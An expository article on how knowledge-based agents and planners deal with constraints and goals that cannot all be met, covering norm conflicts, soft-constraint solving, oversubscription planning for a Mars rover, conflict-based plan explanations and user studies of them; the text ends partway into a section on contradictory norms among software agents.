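# How knowledge-based agents handle constraints that cannot all be met

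## What it means for an agent's constraints to conflict

A knowledge-based agent is a program that stores explicit statements about the world, its own actions and the rules that apply to it, and uses a separate reasoner to decide what to do. Someone can change the agent's behaviour by editing the statements alone. Researchers work on such agents in automated planning, constraint programming and the study of norms. A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action or a state, usually under a condition.

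An agent's constraints conflict when no available course of action satisfies all those that apply. The people who write the constraints can easily create a conflict by writing too many. For example, a delivery robot may have a deadline, a speed limit and an instruction to keep two metres away from pedestrians, and on a crowded afternoon no route meets all three. What the agent then does depends on its designers' earlier decisions, and the notation alone determines surprisingly many of them.

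### How designers write down goals and rules

A planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions with preconditions and effects, and goals. The classic notation for such tasks is STRIPS, from 1971. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, extended STRIPS to cover several goals at once, actions that take time, and norms. In their disaster-relief example, the agent can build a shelter if the area is secure and empty of people and the agent has detected no shock. Building it takes four units of time, and the effects are that the shelter stands and that people may return. A goal in the same notation is a list of conditions and a number for the value of achieving them.

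Their norms have five parts: a marker for obligation or prohibition, the action that triggers the norm, the action it requires or forbids, a deadline, and a penalty. For example, ⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩ means that once the agent has detected a shock, it must not build a shelter within three time units, or it incurs a penalty of 5.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) represents a norm by the agent who holds it, a behaviour, a context, and whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. This representation includes no penalty for violating a norm, so a reasoner can't compare plans by totalling the penalties for the norms each one violates. It needs some other ground for letting one norm override another.

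A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, so if no plan can meet it, the problem has no solution. A soft constraint is one that a plan may break, with a stated penalty or rank. People rarely mark the difference in ordinary language. *Soft constraint processing* (Schiex, 2005) gives the example of a university timetable in which nobody can be in two rooms at once and a powerful professor would rather not teach on Friday afternoons. The classical notation records both in the same form, so a solver treats the professor's preference as a hard constraint.

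### Where conflicts come from

Some rules contradict each other whatever the circumstances. A listener told both "help me cook" and "do not help me cook", with no conditions attached, cannot obey both. The legal theorist Hamner Hill calls this a normative contradiction, and *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) adopts his test for it, which is whether joint compliance is possible. Such conflicts usually arise when different authorities impose the rules. They are also the easiest kind to catch early, because a checker can find them from the rules alone, without information about the agent's surroundings.

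Other rules are generally compatible and conflict only in some situations. In an example from Olson and colleagues, an agent is told "you must help cook on Monday" and then "you cannot help cook in the morning". The rules conflict only on Monday morning, when their contexts overlap. A checker can compute that overlap in advance if the rules state their contexts explicitly, but many conflicts depend on facts that nobody wrote into the rules, such as a blocked road or an injured passenger. Conflicts involving permissions can also depend on what the agent does. In the Kelsenian paper's auction example, a norm that requires bidding conflicts with a permission not to bid only if the agent uses the permission.

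Deciding whether two rules conflict also requires working out what each rule implies. In the calculus of Olson and colleagues, an obligation implies obligations to do more general things, so whoever must wear a helmet must wear head protection. A prohibition implies prohibitions on more specific things, so whoever must not help cook must not help cook vegetables. Olson and colleagues argue that "you must cook on Monday" does not conflict with "helping to cook in the morning is optional", because the duty to cook does not imply a duty to cook in any particular way, and the listener can fulfil it without helping anybody. Earlier work treated this pair as a conflict to be resolved in favour of the more specific rule. A detector with the wrong account of what an obligation implies will report conflicts that do not exist, and the agent may give up a rule unnecessarily.

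The remaining source has nothing to do with rules disagreeing. Suppose a robot has ten units of battery charge and three errands that use four units each. Any two errands fit, and all three do not. No errand contradicts another, and no inspection of the goals as sentences would turn up a problem; one has to do the arithmetic, or in a realistic case search through the plans. (The three errands form what planners call a minimal unsolvable subset, a set of goals that cannot be achieved together although every smaller selection from it can.)

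In each of these cases, the solver's search ends without a plan, but the sensible repairs differ. A flat contradiction usually calls for a correction by whoever wrote the rules. A clash on Monday mornings calls for an exception, and a shortage of charge calls for fewer errands or a bigger battery. An agent that learns only that there is no plan has no basis for choosing a repair.

### Rules an agent cannot break, and rules it can

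Designers can build a norm into an agent through regimentation, which makes violation impossible, or through enforcement, which allows violation but attaches a consequence to it, usually a sanction. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a system as a network of states in which every possible history is a path. Regimentation closes the paths on which an agent breaks the norm, while enforcement leaves them open. Shams and colleagues point out that a regimented norm is a hard constraint and an enforced norm is a soft one.

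Regimentation guarantees compliance, but somebody must program the agent directly or put up a physical barrier, and *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) calls the regimentation of all actions often difficult or impossible. Regimentation also allows no exceptions. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, gives the case of a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency, which a car with a regimented limit would prevent.

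Enforcement requires someone to notice the violation, and monitors do not see everything. Someone must also impose the sanction. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes enforcement by a single central authority, by a subset of the agents acting as police, and by agents that enforce norms on themselves. A planner that includes penalties in its own calculations is of the last kind. Sanctions may themselves need enforcing. In an example from the *Governing Governance* dissertation, a passenger should buy a train ticket and should pay a fine if he boards without one. If he refuses to pay, the guard should throw him off the train. Logicians call the duty to pay the fine a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that applies only once another obligation has been broken.

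The choice between regimenting and enforcing a norm also determines what happens in a conflict, often without anyone intending it. If two regimented norms clash, the agent has no plan. If a regimented norm clashes with an enforced one, the agent always violates the enforced one, whatever the penalty. Regimenting a rule therefore ranks it above all the enforced ones, so a designer who regiments a trivial rule because it was easy to build in ranks it above important rules that were harder to build in. The agent can weigh one norm against the other only when both are enforced. Shams and colleagues argue for leaving that comparison open, because an agent may do better to violate a norm if compliance would put an important goal, or a more important norm, out of reach. However, if the penalty is too low, the agent will violate the norm routinely, not just in emergencies.

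### Rules that hold normally

There is another way for a rule to give way, and it involves no penalty. A strict rule has no exceptions: whenever its condition holds, its conclusion follows. A defeasible rule holds normally, but a strict or preferred rule can override it. Olson and colleagues build on the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980, in which a defeasible rule has three parts:

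- a prerequisite, which must follow from what the reasoner already knows;
- one or more justifications, which nothing the reasoner knows may contradict;
- a consequent, which the reasoner then adds to its conclusions.

Suppose your sister said weeks ago, "Do not help me cook." A reasoner can conclude by default that she does not want help with the vegetables, as long as she has said nothing since to contradict it. If she now says, "Help me cook these vegetables," the default no longer applies and the reasoner stops drawing that conclusion.

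Default rules alone do not guarantee a single answer. In the textbook case, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A reasoner that applies the Quaker rule first concludes that he was a pacifist, which blocks the Republican rule. If it applies the Republican rule first, it concludes the opposite. Each result is internally consistent, and the two rules give no reason to prefer either. The usual remedy is to give one rule explicit priority, so that it applies before the other.

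According to Olson and colleagues, designers of multi-agent systems mostly take their priorities from three legal maxims: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. In the kitchen example, the order about the vegetables is both more specific and more recent than the general ban, so the first two maxims agree. If the ban had come after the order, they would conflict. A designer who adopts more than one maxim therefore still has to rank them.

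An agent that breaks a soft constraint commits a violation, while an agent that acts against an overridden rule does not, even if both do exactly the same thing. For example, an agent that builds its shelter too early under a soft constraint violates a norm and incurs a penalty of 5. If a ban on building has an exception for emergencies, an agent that builds in an emergency violates nothing, because the ban does not apply.

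### When a standard solver finds nothing

Constraint programming offers the most general treatment of the problem. A constraint satisfaction problem has variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and constraints that list which combinations of values are acceptable. A solution gives every variable a value and satisfies every constraint. If no solution exists, the problem is over-constrained.

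Barták's *Guide to Constraint Programming* (1998) illustrates conflicting constraints with a robot that has to get dressed. It owns a red and a white shirt, Cordovan shoes and sneakers, and blue, denim and grey trousers. The red shirt goes only with the grey trousers, and the white shirt only with the blue or the denim. Sneakers go only with the denim trousers, and Cordovans only with the grey. The only shirt and shoes that go together are the white shirt and the Cordovans. All twelve possible outfits break at least one of these rules. The robot must wear the white shirt with the Cordovans, but the Cordovans require the grey trousers, which go only with the red shirt.

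A standard solver reports only that there is no solution. It does not identify the outfits that come close, even though the robot still has to wear something. Whoever wrote the problem then has to loosen constraints by hand and try again, a process that Schiex calls extremely time-consuming and rarely formalised.

In *Partial constraint satisfaction* (1992), Freuder and Wallace proposed looking for an assignment that satisfies as many constraints as possible when they cannot all be met. Their more general model considers weaker problems, each of which accepts everything the original accepts and more, and measures how far each one lies from the original. The aim is to solve the nearest weaker problem that has a solution. Barták lists four ways to weaken the robot's problem: buy new shoes, decide that a white shirt goes with sneakers after all, stop requiring the shirt and shoes to match, or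 go barefoot. Formally, each of these adds acceptable combinations to some constraint.

If distance is the number of combinations added, five outfits tie, each of them one addition away:

- white shirt, sneakers, denim;
- white shirt, Cordovans, blue;
- white shirt, Cordovans, denim;
- white shirt, Cordovans, grey;
- red shirt, Cordovans, grey.

The robot can now get dressed, but because counting treats all rules as equally important, it has no way to choose among the five outfits. In Barták's *Modelling Soft Constraints*, the fashion consultant therefore ranks the rules. Shirt and trousers must match, shoes and trousers should match if at all possible, and a match between shirt and shoes would be nice. That leaves two of the five outfits, the white shirt with denim and sneakers and the red shirt with grey trousers and Cordovans. If the consultant swaps the two lower ranks, the answer changes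 to the white shirt and Cordovans with either blue or denim trousers, even though the wardrobe is the same.

Weighted constraint satisfaction uses numbers instead of ranks. Each constraint assigns a penalty to each combination of values, from 0 for no violation up to a limit k for an unacceptable one, and the solver looks for the assignment with the lowest total. Any total that reaches k counts as a failure, so a hard constraint is one whose violation carries a penalty of k. Schiex notes that older models are special cases: setting k to 1 gives the classical problem, and giving every violation a penalty of 1 with no limit on the total gives the problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible.

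### Three comparisons of the same two plans

All these methods need a way to rank imperfect plans, and reasonable ways of ranking them can give different results. Suppose the penalties for breaking rules A, B and C are 5, 3 and 3, and the agent has only two plans. Plan 1 breaks A, and Plan 2 breaks B and C. Plan 1 is better if the agent minimizes the total penalty (5 against 6), but Plan 2 is better if it minimizes the largest single penalty (3 against 5).

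| Comparison | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Plan 1 |
| Lexicographic order, A first | breaks A | keeps A | Plan 2 |
| Set inclusion | {A} | {B, C} | none |

A weighted sum compares plans by the total weight of the rules each one breaks. A lexicographic order compares them on the most important rule first and uses lower ones only to break ties, so B and C don't affect the choice here. Set inclusion ranks one plan above another only if the rules it breaks are a proper subset of the rules the other breaks. It would rank plan 1, which breaks only A, above a third plan that broke both A and B, but it doesn't rank {A} against {B, C}.

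The weighted sum depends on weights that someone has to supply. If A's weight is 7, the choice changes to plan 2. If each rule weighs more than all the rules below it combined, the weighted sum gives the same choices as a lexicographic order; Schiex sets a conversion of this kind as an exercise for students. Knapp, Schiendorfer and Reif (2014), in *Quality over Quantity in Soft Constraints*, call finding good weights "notoriously hard in practice", especially when the constraints come from several independent sources.

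Their case study shows how weights can introduce preferences that nobody stated. Two power plants share a schedule. The first has three output ranges, ranked acceptable, good and best. The second plant's top preference is to avoid abrupt changes in output, and below that it has two preferred ranges that are not ranked against each other. Assigning weights from the bottom of each ranking up gives the first plant's top preference a weight of 3 and the second's a weight of 2. A schedule that violates the second plant's top preference therefore beats one that violates the first's, only because the first plant's ranking has more levels.

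A lexicographic order does without the numbers but is severe in a different way, because it ranks a plan that breaks a hundred minor rules above a plan that breaks A. Knapp and colleagues consider this reasonable when breaking an important constraint would be "absolutely detrimental", but doubtful when the aim is to spread violations more fairly. Ethical rules are obvious candidates for this treatment, and Hosobe (2024) has implemented a solver for ranked constraints that include ethical norms.

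Ranking A above B and above C does not settle the example either. Knapp and colleagues define two readings of such a ranking, and people who rank rules seldom say which they mean. On the first reading, breaking A is worse than breaking any number of less important rules, so plan 2 is better. On the second, breaking A is worse than breaking B alone or C alone, but it may or may not be worse than breaking both.

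Leaving a comparison open is partly a drawback for a solver, because it can discard fewer candidates during the search. Knapp and colleagues still see a use for it. When two solutions are incomparable, the system can alert its users to a missing preference, which they can then supply.

### Weights and levels in answer set programming

Many knowledge-based agents make these comparisons in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which a solver returns the sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that satisfy the rules. In a planning program, each answer set typically describes one plan. *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019) defines the standard version of the language. An ordinary rule has a head, which is a conclusion, and a body, which is the set of conditions under which the conclusion follows. A rule without a head is a hard constraint,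 and the solver discards any answer set in which its body holds. A weak constraint has a weight and a priority level. If its body holds in an answer set, the solver keeps the answer set but adds the weight to its penalty at that level.

To pick the best answer set, the solver adds up the weights at each level separately. It then compares totals from the highest level down, and the first level at which two answer sets differ decides between them. So within a level ASP computes a weighted sum, and across levels it applies a lexicographic order. The three rules of the example look like this:

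```
:~ broken(a). [5@1, a]
:~ broken(b). [3@1, b]
:~ broken(c). [3@1, c]
```

When all the rules are on level 1, the agent chooses plan 1, which has a total penalty of 5, over plan 2, which has 6. Changing the first line to `5@2` makes the agent rank that rule above the others instead of weighing them together, so it chooses plan 2, which has no penalty on level 2.

The letters at the end of each line are labels that keep the violations distinct. The standard treats violated weak constraints as a set of entries, each with a weight, a level and a label, and a set contains no duplicates. Without the letters, the entries for B and C would be identical and count only once. Plan 2 would then have a total weight of 3 instead of 6 and beat plan 1, with no error message.

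Weak constraints help only if some answer set satisfies the hard ones. If none does, the program has no best answer set, and by the standard's convention, every yes-or-no query about a specific fact is true. A query counts as true if it holds in all answer sets, which is trivially the case when there are none. An agent that asks an over-constrained program whether a corridor is safe gets a yes, and it also gets a yes if it asks whether the corridor is unsafe. The agent therefore has to check that the program has an answer set before relying on its answers.

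### What an agent can do about a conflict

The simplest response is to report failure. This requires no extra information, and it is correct when every constraint really is hard. But it is little use to a robot halfway across a road, because stopping there also has consequences.

The agent can also drop a goal. Shams and colleagues allow for this by defining a solution as any sequence of actions that achieves at least one of the goals. Dropping a goal helps when the agent is short of time or charge. It helps less when two rules contradict each other, because they may do so whatever the agent's goals are.

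Ranking or weighting constraints requires someone to specify in advance how much each one matters, either as an order or as numbers. The agent can then act without delay, and it keeps every constraint for future decisions.

Rewriting a rule to resolve a conflict also changes how the rule applies in future cases. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) addresses which norms an agent should keep and which it should modify or remove. The 2018 paper on norms revision describes a supervisor that watches how agents in a running system behave under the current norms and decides which ones to revise. A well-chosen exception keeps the same conflict from recurring, but a badly chosen one continues to apply in situations that nobody had in mind when the rule changed.

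The agent can instead ask a person. This takes time and requires someone to be available, and the agent must recognise that its rules do not settle the question. Set inclusion reveals such cases, as do the partial rankings of Knapp and colleagues. A weighted sum rarely does, because it gives every plan a number, and one plan comes out ahead unless two totals are equal.

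## A rover with more goals than resources

Scientists on a Mars mission usually want more observations than the rover can make. Every drive and measurement uses energy and time, so the rover reaches only a few rocks before its next set of commands arrives. Smith pointed out in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (2004) that NASA has the same problem when it schedules the Hubble telescope or the antennas of the Deep Space Network. Most planning programs at the time accepted a single list of goals and reported failure unless they could achieve every goal on it.

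Mission staff may even ask for too much on purpose. Engineers on Earth find it hard to predict how much energy a rover will have left, so with an onboard planner described in Tech Briefs, they can send more requests than the rover can fulfil, each with a priority. The rover then chooses among them based on the resources it actually has.

In a slightly simplified version of Smith's example, a rover starts at a base with 9 units of energy. Driving from the base to location 1 or location 2 uses 4 units, and driving to location 3 uses 6. Driving between locations 1 and 2 uses 2 units, between 1 and 3 uses 5, and between 2 and 3 uses 4. Taking an image uses 1 unit and taking a sample uses 3. The scientists want an image at location 1, an image at location 2 and a sample at location 3. The rover has enough energy for any one of these observations, which would use 5, 5 and 9 units respectively.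 It can also take both images, using 8 units, because the two locations are close together. It can't combine the sample with an image, which would take at least 12 units.

### The most value within a budget

An oversubscription planning task extends an ordinary planning task with:

- a cost of zero or more for each action;
- a division of the goals into hard goals and soft goals;
- a value u(p) for each soft goal p;
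- a bound b on the total cost.

A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves all the hard goals and costs no more than b. The best plan achieves the soft goals with the highest total value. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, use this definition without the values because they doubt users can supply them.

In the rover example, b is 9, there are no hard goals, and the three observations are soft goals. Each image is worth 6 and the sample is worth 10. The best plan takes both images, for a value of 12. A greedy planner, which considers requests from most to least valuable and accepts each one that still fits, would take the sample first and not have enough energy left for either image.

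Smith notes that greedy selection works reasonably well for some Earth-observing satellites, because the resources needed for one observation hardly depend on which others the satellite makes. For a rover, the resources needed for one goal depend heavily on which others it pursues. A planner that treats the goals as independent would add the separate estimates for the two images, get 5 + 5 = 10 units, and reject the pair as needing more than the rover has.

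Smith's remedy was to first solve a simpler orienteering problem, in which a salesman with a fixed amount of petrol tries to collect as much prize money as possible from a network of cities. His program turns locations and experiments into cities and scientific values into prizes, finds a good route, and passes the chosen goals to an ordinary planner in the order of that route. The planner still has to work out the details, because the route doesn't account for experiments that share steps or interfere with each other.

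Smith tested a partial implementation on random fields of 10 to 100 rocks, with one to three experiments at each rock. On average, it collected 10% to 30% more value than greedy selection, depending on how dense the goals were. The advantage shrank when goals were plentiful and disappeared when the rover had ample energy. He calls these comparisons preliminary.

### Value minus cost

Net-benefit planning drops the bound and subtracts the cost of the actions from the value of the goals. The utility of a plan π is then

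u(π) = (total value of the soft goals that π achieves) − (cost of π).

For the rover, the two definitions give different answers:

| Plan | Energy | Value | Value − energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both images | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Sample only | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Image at 2, then sample | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| All three | 15 | 22 | 7 |

The plan with the highest net benefit makes all three observations and needs 15 units, more than this rover has. Maximizing net benefit suits an agent that can buy more of a resource, but this rover can't buy more charge when its battery is empty.

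The scale of the values also matters more for net benefit than under a bound. If the scientists halve all three values, to 3, 3 and 5, every trip uses more energy than its observations are worth, and the best net-benefit plan is to stay at the base. Under a bound, halving the values doesn't change the best plan, because both images together are still worth more than the sample. To use net benefit, someone therefore has to decide how many units of energy an image is worth, while a bound only requires them to compare observations with each other.

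Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, the standard input language for planners. Its third version, PDDL3, lets the author name a preference and charge for its violation:

```
(:goal (and (preference img1 (have-image loc1))
            (preference img2 (have-image loc2))
            (preference smp3 (have-sample loc3))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 6 (is-violated img1))
                     (* 6 (is-violated img2))
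                     (* 10 (is-violated smp3))))
```

The metric is a weighted sum of violations, so the planner loses as little value as possible. The battery limit has to be encoded in the actions. Adding the energy used to the metric makes the task one of net benefit.

PDDL3 preferences can also apply to the whole course of a plan, for example that the rover should always keep its camera covered while driving, or should upload one image before another. This makes them well suited to expressing rules of conduct as well as goals.

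### Collect or forgo

A planner for soft goals seems to need two abilities, choosing which goals to pursue and finding a cheap way to achieve them. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed that a planner with only the second ability is enough. They translate a net-benefit task into an ordinary one, in which all goals are hard and the planner just looks for the cheapest plan. The translation makes these changes:

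1. Each original action gets an extra precondition, that the plan is still in "normal mode".
2. A new action called *end* costs nothing and switches the plan to "end mode". No action switches it back.
3. Each soft goal p gets a stand-in p′, which is a hard goal.
4. Two new actions can achieve p′, both only in end mode. The action *collect(p)* costs nothing but requires p to be true. The action *forgo(p)* requires p to be false and costs u(p).

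Collecting a soft goal and forgoing it both use up the same marker, which no action restores, so a plan contains exactly one of these actions for each soft goal. The rover's plan for both images becomes the following sequence: drive to location 1, take the image, drive to location 2, take the image, end, collect the first image, collect the second image, forgo the sample. The plan costs 18, with 8 for driving and imaging and 10 for forgoing the sample.

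The proof that this works takes a few lines. A translated plan π′ costs as much as the original plan π plus the value of every soft goal that π misses. The value missed is the total value of all soft goals minus the value achieved. Hence

cost(π′) = cost(π) + (total value) − (value achieved) = (total value) − u(π).

The total value is the same for all plans (22 here), so the translated plan with the lowest cost has the highest net benefit. Staying at the base costs 22, taking both images costs 18, and making all three observations costs 15.

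This translation has no cost bound, so the task itself has to include the rover's battery as a quantity that actions use up and that can't fall below zero. With 9 units of battery, the planner can no longer construct a plan that makes all three observations. If the scientists don't mind how much battery the rover uses, they can also set the cost of the rover's own actions to zero. A translated plan then costs the value of the observations it skips. This is 10 for the plan that takes the two images and 12 for the plan that takes the sample, so the planner again chooses the images.

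The same scheme handles penalties. Keyder and Geffner give the example of a utility of −10 on "p and q", which makes a plan 10 units worse if both hold at the end. They replace it with a reward of 10 for ending in a state where p and q don't both hold, then translate that reward as before. This method covers only the final state. Percassi and Gerevini, in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, extend the approach to PDDL3 preferences about the whole course of a plan.

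Keyder and Geffner tested their translation on problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition. Gamer, the best specialised planner, solved 71 of the 180 original problems optimally, while HSP*0, an ordinary planner, solved 78 of the translated ones. They also tested planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing the best. The ordinary planner LAMA found the best known plan for 97 of 110 problems according to their table (98 according to their text), compared with 34 for the strongest specialised planner.

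But the planners differed in more than their treatment of soft goals. The specialised version of HSP* was easy to beat because it more or less tried every subset of the soft goals in turn. A third planner, Mips-XXL, solved slightly fewer problems after translation (50 instead of 55). An earlier comparison by Benton and colleagues had favoured a specialised planner. Keyder and Geffner attributed this to a poor cost estimate in the ordinary planner, which led it to forgo every soft goal. The method carries this risk because forgoing every soft goal is always the easiest way to finish a translated task.

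Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, argues that for many real problems planners should support oversubscription directly rather than translating the problem into another form. Speck also developed search methods that do this.

### Which goals conflict

The scientists can see from the *forgo* actions which goals the planner dropped, but not why, or what else they could have dropped instead. The planner compares costs and drops goals whose cost is too high, without ever identifying a conflict as such.

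Researchers identify conflicts by computing all the minimal unsolvable subsets of the goals, such as the three errands that together were too much for the robot's battery. The counterpart of these subsets is the minimal correction set, a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily.

Let a be the image at location 1, b the sample at location 3, and c the image at location 2. With 9 units of energy, the conflicts are {a, b}, which would take 13 units, and {b, c}, which would take 12. A repair has to remove at least one goal from each conflict. Removing b resolves both conflicts. If the rover keeps b, it has to drop both a and c. The minimal repairs are therefore {b} and {a, c}. Removing {a, b} would also work, but it isn't minimal because removing b alone is enough.

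In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one goal with every conflict. A set is minimal if removing any goal from it would leave it sharing no goal with some conflict, so {a, c} counts even though {b} has fewer members.

When each goal has a value, the best plan within the budget always drops the correction set that is worth least. Dropping the sample (b) loses 10 and dropping the images (a and c) loses 12, so the rover gives up the sample. If the sample were worth 13, the rover would give up the images instead. The conflicts would stay the same, because they depend only on the map and the battery.

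A straightforward way to compute the conflicts is to test sets of goals from smallest to largest. In the example, the planner finds a plan for each single goal and for {a, c}, but none for {a, b} or {b, c}. It needn't test all three goals together, because any set that contains a conflict is also unsolvable. The amount of computation grows quickly for larger tasks. Nineteen goals have 524,287 non-empty subsets, and to show that one is unsolvable, the planner has to rule out every plan within the bound.

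*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) presented two methods, one that finds all the conflicts and one that finds only those relevant to a user's question. On adapted competition problems, the first was reasonably feasible and the second was much faster. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues) then sped up the search by handling many states at once and pruning. It also allowed goals written in temporal logic, such as "deliver package 0 before package 1".

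The program answers users' questions about the plan rather than showing them the raw list of conflicts. Suppose the rover's current plan takes both images, and a scientist asks why it doesn't take the sample. The program looks up the conflicts that contain b and removes b from each, which leaves {a} and {c}. It then answers that the sample conflicts with each of the two images. If she asks how she could get the sample, the program uses the correction sets that leave b in place and answers that she would have to give up both images. The two kinds of answer are easy to mix up, but she has to resolve every conflict the program lists, whereas she only has to choose one of the corrections.

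The program can use the same data when a task has no plan. If the scientist insists on all three observations, it can answer "Why is there no plan?" with the conflicts and "How can I make it solvable?" with the corrections. But a conflict between two observations doesn't show whether the battery, the time or the route causes it, so she can't tell whether a bigger battery would help.

### Do explanations help people choose?

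Eifler and Hoffmann ran the first user study, with six planning researchers from one group at Saarland University. The participants knew the theory but not the task, which was to plan deliveries of five packages with two trucks and very little fuel. They had eleven wishes, including deliveries, the order of deliveries and a road that one truck should avoid. Each wish had a value from 1 to 3, and the highest achievable total was 14. In each of up to ten rounds, a participant chose which wishes to enforce, and the planner returned a plan or reported that none existed.

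Three of the researchers could ask why a plan didn't fulfill a wish. All three reached a total of 9, after an average of 6.3 rounds. Of the three who couldn't ask, one gave up after five rounds, and the other two used all ten rounds and reached an average total of 8.5. Including the one who gave up, this group's average total was 7.3. The researchers who had the explanations rated the explanations' helpfulness at 3.66 out of 5.

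Eifler and Hoffmann consider the groups too small for statistics, and a half-point difference between a group of three and a group of two is not much evidence of anything. The most useful finding was a complaint that the tool offered no explanation when wishes couldn't all be met. Almost everyone started by enforcing such a set of wishes, but the tool could only answer questions about an existing plan.

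In 2022, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues reported a larger study in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*. They recruited crowd workers and collected 100 runs for each of three tasks, half with explanations and half without. One task was again about deliveries, and another was about a parent who had to drive children around and do the shopping in one afternoon. The third task, which produced 102 conflicts, was about a Mars rover with ten observations to make, limited power and fixed time windows for uploading data.

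Participants who were given explanations reached higher totals throughout the afternoon task, and from about the fifteenth minute of the delivery task. Both differences were statistically significant. In the rover task, the group with explanations was quicker at first, but the others caught up and the final difference was negligible (p = 0.88 for the means). The gap was wider among people who had already used the tool for another task, but still not significant. The benefit was therefore least clear in the task with the most conflicts, where people would most want help.

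The comparison is also flawed because the researchers excluded people in the explanation group who never asked a question, but had no matching way to exclude inattentive people from the other group. This probably made the explanations look somewhat better than they are.

### A language model as interpreter

Fouilhé and colleagues (2026) tested a different way of delivering the same explanations. Their system puts a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, between the user and the planner. The model suggests questions, translates the user's question into one of six formal types, and turns the resulting list of conflicts and corrections into a conversational answer. An ordinary planner still makes the plans, and a separate program computes the conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues justify this division by arguing that language models are unreliable at planning, which may not hold for newer models. The division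 also lets somebody check the model's answer against a computed list.

The researchers recruited 131 people online and gave them another parent's afternoon, this time with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Each goal had a value, and the highest achievable total was 27. Participants had 15 minutes and were offered a bonus for getting close to that total. Sixty-six used the conversational system, while the other 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers built from templates.

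| | Conversation | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best total (of 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Questions per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in totals isn't significant, but people who used the conversational system rated it as significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task less difficult. They asked half as many questions, though a single question such as "Can I enforce any other goals?" could trigger many queries. Each person triggered about 42 queries on average.

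In the conversation group, people who asked more questions also got higher totals (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that engaging with the system helps people plan better. It could equally mean that diligent people both ask more questions and plan better.

The study included no group without explanations, because the 2022 study had already made that comparison. It therefore shows that people prefer the conversation, but not whether the conversation improves their decisions. The researchers checked 100 of the questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly, but they didn't measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate. A fluent summary that leaves out a conflict could lead a user to enforce goals that can't all be met, although the planner would then report that no plan exists.

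### Choosing without numbers

All the value-based methods in this section assume that somebody can state what each goal is worth before planning starts. Smith disputes this in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, drawing on experience with Mars rover missions. He argues that people begin planning before they have settled their goals and objectives, and that planning should help them settle these. Geologists and atmospheric scientists who share a rover may have no common scale for valuing observations, and any of them may change their minds on learning that a favourite observation rules out five others.

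Eifler and her co-authors reply that people don't need a scale if they can see the conflicts. In the rover example, the scientists only have to decide whether they would rather have the sample or both images. They can discuss that without agreeing that an image is worth 6.

The user studies don't test this reply directly, because every participant received numbers. Eifler and Hoffmann admit that this contradicts their premise, and explain that crowd workers have no preferences about imaginary packages. Participants therefore had to maximise a known sum, which, as the 2022 study notes, existing algorithms could have done for them. The results are evidence that seeing conflicts helps people work through trade-offs. Testing whether people with real, unsettled preferences end up happier with their plans would require a study with actual mission scientists, and the researchers found such experts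 hard to recruit.

The reply is also weaker for larger tasks. People can easily choose between two possible repairs, but they can't compare 313 one by one, so they need some way to narrow them down. In the 2022 study, a common strategy in both groups was to start with the goals that had the highest values. Without values, people would have to start from a rough sense of what matters most, which is already a partial ranking.

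However, the numbers can be less exact than the objection implies. If each image is worth 6, the rover takes the images whenever the sample is worth less than 12. A scientist therefore doesn't have to decide between 7 and 11 for the sample, and needs to think harder only when unsure between 11 and 13, which fall on either side of 12. The correction sets also help, because they show which totals the planner is comparing.

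Showing people the conflicts also requires that someone be available to review them. A team on Earth can spend a morning on the next day's plan, but if a rover detects a low battery when it is already at a distant rock, it has to choose using the priorities it already has.

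## Software agents given contradictory rules

A bigger battery would let the rover make all three observations, but extra resources don't help an agent whose rules contradict each other. *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments* (Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2007) describes software agents that exchange information under a set of norms. One norm forbids everyone to share any information with agent ag1. A later norm obliges everyone to share one item, info1, with all other agents. An agent that holds info1 must then break one of these norms. If it sends the item to ag1, it breaks the ban immediately, and if it doesn't, it breaks the duty to share once the deadline passes.

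Designers can't always catch contradictory rules before the system starts, because the agents' own actions create new norms. For example, when one agent agrees to sell something to another, a rule can create an obligation for the buyer to pay within five ticks of the system clock. A program therefore has to check each new norm for contradictions as it arrives.

### How a program finds the conflict

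Kollingbaum and colleagues write a norm as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition on an action. It also lists the agents and roles it applies to, any constraints on the action's variables, and three times: when someone declared the norm, when it takes effect and when it expires. Without the agents, roles and times, the two norms look like this:

```
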